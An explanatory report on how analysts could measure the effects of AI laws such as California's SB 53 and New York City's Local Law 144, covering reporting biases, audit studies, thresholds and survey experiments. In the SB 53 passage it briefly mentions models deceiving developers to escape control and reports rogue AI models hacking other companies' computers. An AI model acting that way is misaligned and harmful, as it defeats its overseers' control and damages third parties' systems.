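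A voluntary policy raises a further problem, because the company chooses when to adopt it. A developer may publish a safety policy because it is about to train a much more capable model, which it would have tested more heavily anyway. With either method, the extra testing would look like an effect of the policy. Weights fitted to past data can't correct for this, because the company adopted the policy in response to its plans for the future.

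### Reporting rules change the record

Even with perfect donors, an analyst of an incident-reporting law would have trouble with the outcome, because

reported incidents = incidents × share of incidents that the firm detects and reports

Suppose a developer has 20 incidents a year and reports a fifth of them, or 4. A reporting law leads it to monitor its models better. Incidents fall to 15, but the developer now reports 60 per cent of them, or 9. If a comparable developer without the law has 4 reports in both years, the DiD estimate is 5 additional incidents, although the law prevented 5.

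SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident matters as much as the reporting rate. Two of the four kinds require death or bodily injury. A third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to escape control in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A model that breaks into another company's computers, hurts nobody and does modest damage would usually not count. The law did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI models, including one that involved OpenAI (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

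The definition may soon change. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety plans after these incidents, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists expanded incident reporting among the subjects agencies had to make recommendations on. If California widens the definition, the count will jump even if AI models behave as before.

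The public data will also be too coarse for either method. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers submit incident reports confidentially through a state portal. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals, so analysts won't be able to tell which firm reported what. They also have no official count from before 2026 to compare the totals with.

Transparency reports have a similar gap. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, but a developer that published no results before 2026 has no baseline. An outside evaluator's results would be much more useful if it had run the same tests, unchanged, on every developer's models since before the policy began.

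Release dates are public for both adopters and non-adopters, but delays are harder to measure. GovAI measured delays in Europe by comparing each model's launch date there with its American launch date. If a safety policy delays a model everywhere, there is no earlier launch to compare it with. The analyst would need to know when the model was ready, and usually only the developer knows that.

### What the studies of New York's audits counted

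Local Law 144 has the longest record of the three laws. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 as a job applicant would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The employers were a random sample from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates. The search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5 per cent) had posted an audit.

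The compliance rate could be much higher than 5 per cent, because nobody knows how many of the 267 had to comply. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. If a fifth of the 267 used a tool that the law covers, the 14 audits would put compliance at 26 per cent. When Wright and colleagues contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The paper calls this situation "null compliance", because a missing audit does not show that an employer broke the law.

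Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year looking for every published audit and found 116 by November 2024, in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. Of the audits, 53 per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, while only nine of the 386 ratios in Wright's smaller collection were that low. The figures are compatible because an audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to place it in the 53 per cent.

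The reported ratios are weak evidence about bias. In 83 per cent of the audits, the employer or vendor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all these applicants belonged to the group in question. On that extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. If these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share was 28 per cent. Some audits used made-up data, including one in which a random number generator produced the scores.

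The law also allows employers to pool data. This matters for DiD because the audit a firm posts may mostly or entirely measure how other firms used the tool. Pooling different jobs can also hide bias, a problem that *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) says the city's guidance does not address. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for an engineering job and another 100 of each apply for a nursing job. The tool advances 50 men and 30 women in engineering, and 30 men and 50 women in nursing. The impact ratio is 0.6 for each job but 1.0 for the two together.

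The number of violations found depends heavily on who reviews the companies. New York State's Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, so recorded violations could rise sharply in the next few years even if employers comply more.

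### Compliance is not the effect

Suppose 100 employers use screening software before New York City's Local Law 144 takes effect. Afterwards, 5 post an audit and change nothing else, 15 stop using the software and 80 ignore the law. A researcher who finds only the 5 audits by searching websites concludes that the law hardly matters, although it changed how 15 employers hire. Something like this may have happened. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers in the city shied away from the tools altogether, even without enforcement.

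Perfect compliance can also be mistaken for evidence of an effect. If every employer posted an audit but kept using the same tools in the same way, the effect on candidates could be zero.

Trends in published audits can't show the law's effect, because there were no such audits before the law and employers with bad results have a reason not to publish. Auditors told another research team that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new report in 2024. If four employers publish ratios of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in the first year and the one with the lowest ratio publishes nothing in the second, the average rises from 0.85 to 0.9 even if the tools haven't changed.

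To estimate the effect, an analyst would need an outcome recorded before July 2023 for employers inside and outside the city, such as the share of applicants from each group who get an interview. Employers have such data, but no law requires them to share it.

### Firms on either side of a threshold

One alternative to a weighted average of donors is to compare firms just above a legal threshold with firms just below it. A regression discontinuity design, as economists call it, estimates

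effect at the threshold = average outcome just above − average outcome just below

The design assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold and that firms don't choose which side they fall on. Because firms near the threshold are similar in size, the analyst doesn't need to build a match for the largest company.

Comparing firms just above and below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would show only the effect of the additional duties for large developers, such as the framework, because frontier developers below the threshold must still publish transparency reports and report incidents. The result would also apply only to firms with revenue of about $500 million, not to the much larger firms that most concern legislators. There may also be too few firms near the threshold, since a developer whose revenue grows from $300 million to $900 million in a year is never near it in the annual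 figures.

All of SB 53's duties begin at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but developers choose how much compute to use. A company could stop just below the threshold to avoid the law, and it would probably differ from one that crosses the threshold without considering the law. Local Law 144 has the same weakness, because an employer can move a tool out of the law's scope by giving its score slightly less weight than some other criterion.

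A lower revenue threshold would work better. The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 would have covered firms with annual receipts of at least $50 million, and far more firms are near that line. It would also have covered smaller firms that held personal data on more than a million consumers. Suppose it covered 40 per cent of firms just below $50 million and all of those just above, and that the share using AI were 3 percentage points lower just above the line. Crossing the line would raise coverage by only 60 percentage points, so the estimated effect of coverage would be a reduction in AI use of 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 percentage points.

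### The same firm inside and outside the rule

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools widely but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of the law. An analyst could use this difference by running a DiD within each company that hires both in the city and elsewhere.

Suppose that before the law, a company uses software to screen 60 per cent of applications, both for jobs in the city and for jobs elsewhere. A year later, the software screens 10 per cent of applications for jobs in the city and 50 per cent of the rest. The estimated effect is (10 − 60) − (50 − 60) = −40 percentage points. Anything that affects the whole company equally, such as a new head of recruitment or a budget cut, cancels out. The company's size no longer matters because the company is compared with itself.

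This measures how much more the law changed a company's practice inside the city than outside it. If the company cut its use elsewhere by 10 points because it expected similar laws, the full effect in the city is −50 points. The analyst also has to sort jobs by whether the law covers them, which the location on a posting may not show, because Local Law 144 covers remote jobs that report mainly to an office in the city. Jobs in Illinois stopped being a clean comparison in January 2026, when the state's own rules on AI in hiring took effect, and Connecticut's rules will take effect in October 2027, according to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

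Shared suppliers are a less visible problem. Most employers lease their tools, and a vendor that improves its software for New York clients will probably sell the improved version everywhere, so the within-company estimate would miss the improvement. An unregulated supplier could also make its product worse for every client. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which weak safety rules that bind only the firms adapting a general-purpose AI system can make the result less safe. If that happened because the developer relaxed its own efforts, every firm using its system would be affected, and a comparison between those firms would miss the effect. The model describes incentives and does not estimate how often this happens.

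For frontier developers, the equivalent is to compare a company's models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations with its smaller ones, before and after January 2026. If outside evaluators tested both kinds throughout, the comparison would show whether safety results improved more for the models that SB 53 covers. But developers were probably already improving the tests for their most powerful models fastest, which would violate the parallel-trends assumption. Any change in the company's general safety culture, which a framework is supposed to produce, would affect both kinds of model and so cancel out of the comparison.

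### Random assignment in a survey

A survey experiment avoids the search for comparison firms. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, recruited American managers online in August 2019 and kept 1,245 from businesses with at least 50 employees. They randomly assigned each manager to read one of five short texts. Four described regulation, and the control text raised concerns about bias, safety and privacy without mentioning any rule. The managers then reported the number of business processes, from none to ten or more, in which they would use AI in the following year.

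The average answer was 3.4. Managers who had read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act answered 0.55 lower than the control group, a drop of 16 per cent. Descriptions of the regulator for the manager's own industry had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Those who read about the Act also planned to give 3 percentage points more of their AI budget to strategy, mostly by giving less to staff training and software. The budget shares had to add up to 100 per cent, so raising one meant lowering others.

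Because managers were randomly assigned what to read, these differences don't depend on parallel trends or donor weights. They measure how reading about a rule changes what managers say they will do. One result suggests that this is quite different from the effect of the rule itself. Some managers read only a reminder that existing laws, such as those on negligence and employment discrimination, already applied to AI. Their planned use of AI fell by at least as much as it did among managers who read about the new Act, although their legal position had not changed. Lee and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about how existing law applies to AI. It could also be a reaction to any mention of legal risk, which might fade before managers set their budgets.

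The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT by three years. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) published the journal version as *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*. The experiment's method would still work for new rules, but managers of medium-sized businesses can't represent the handful of companies that train frontier models.

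New York City could run a stronger experiment by having the department choose at random which employers to inspect first. If it collected the same hiring data from inspected employers and those still waiting, the difference between the two groups would show how an inspection affects actual hiring. Each group could include hundreds of employers. The estimate would leave out anything the law had already changed at every employer in the city before the inspections began.
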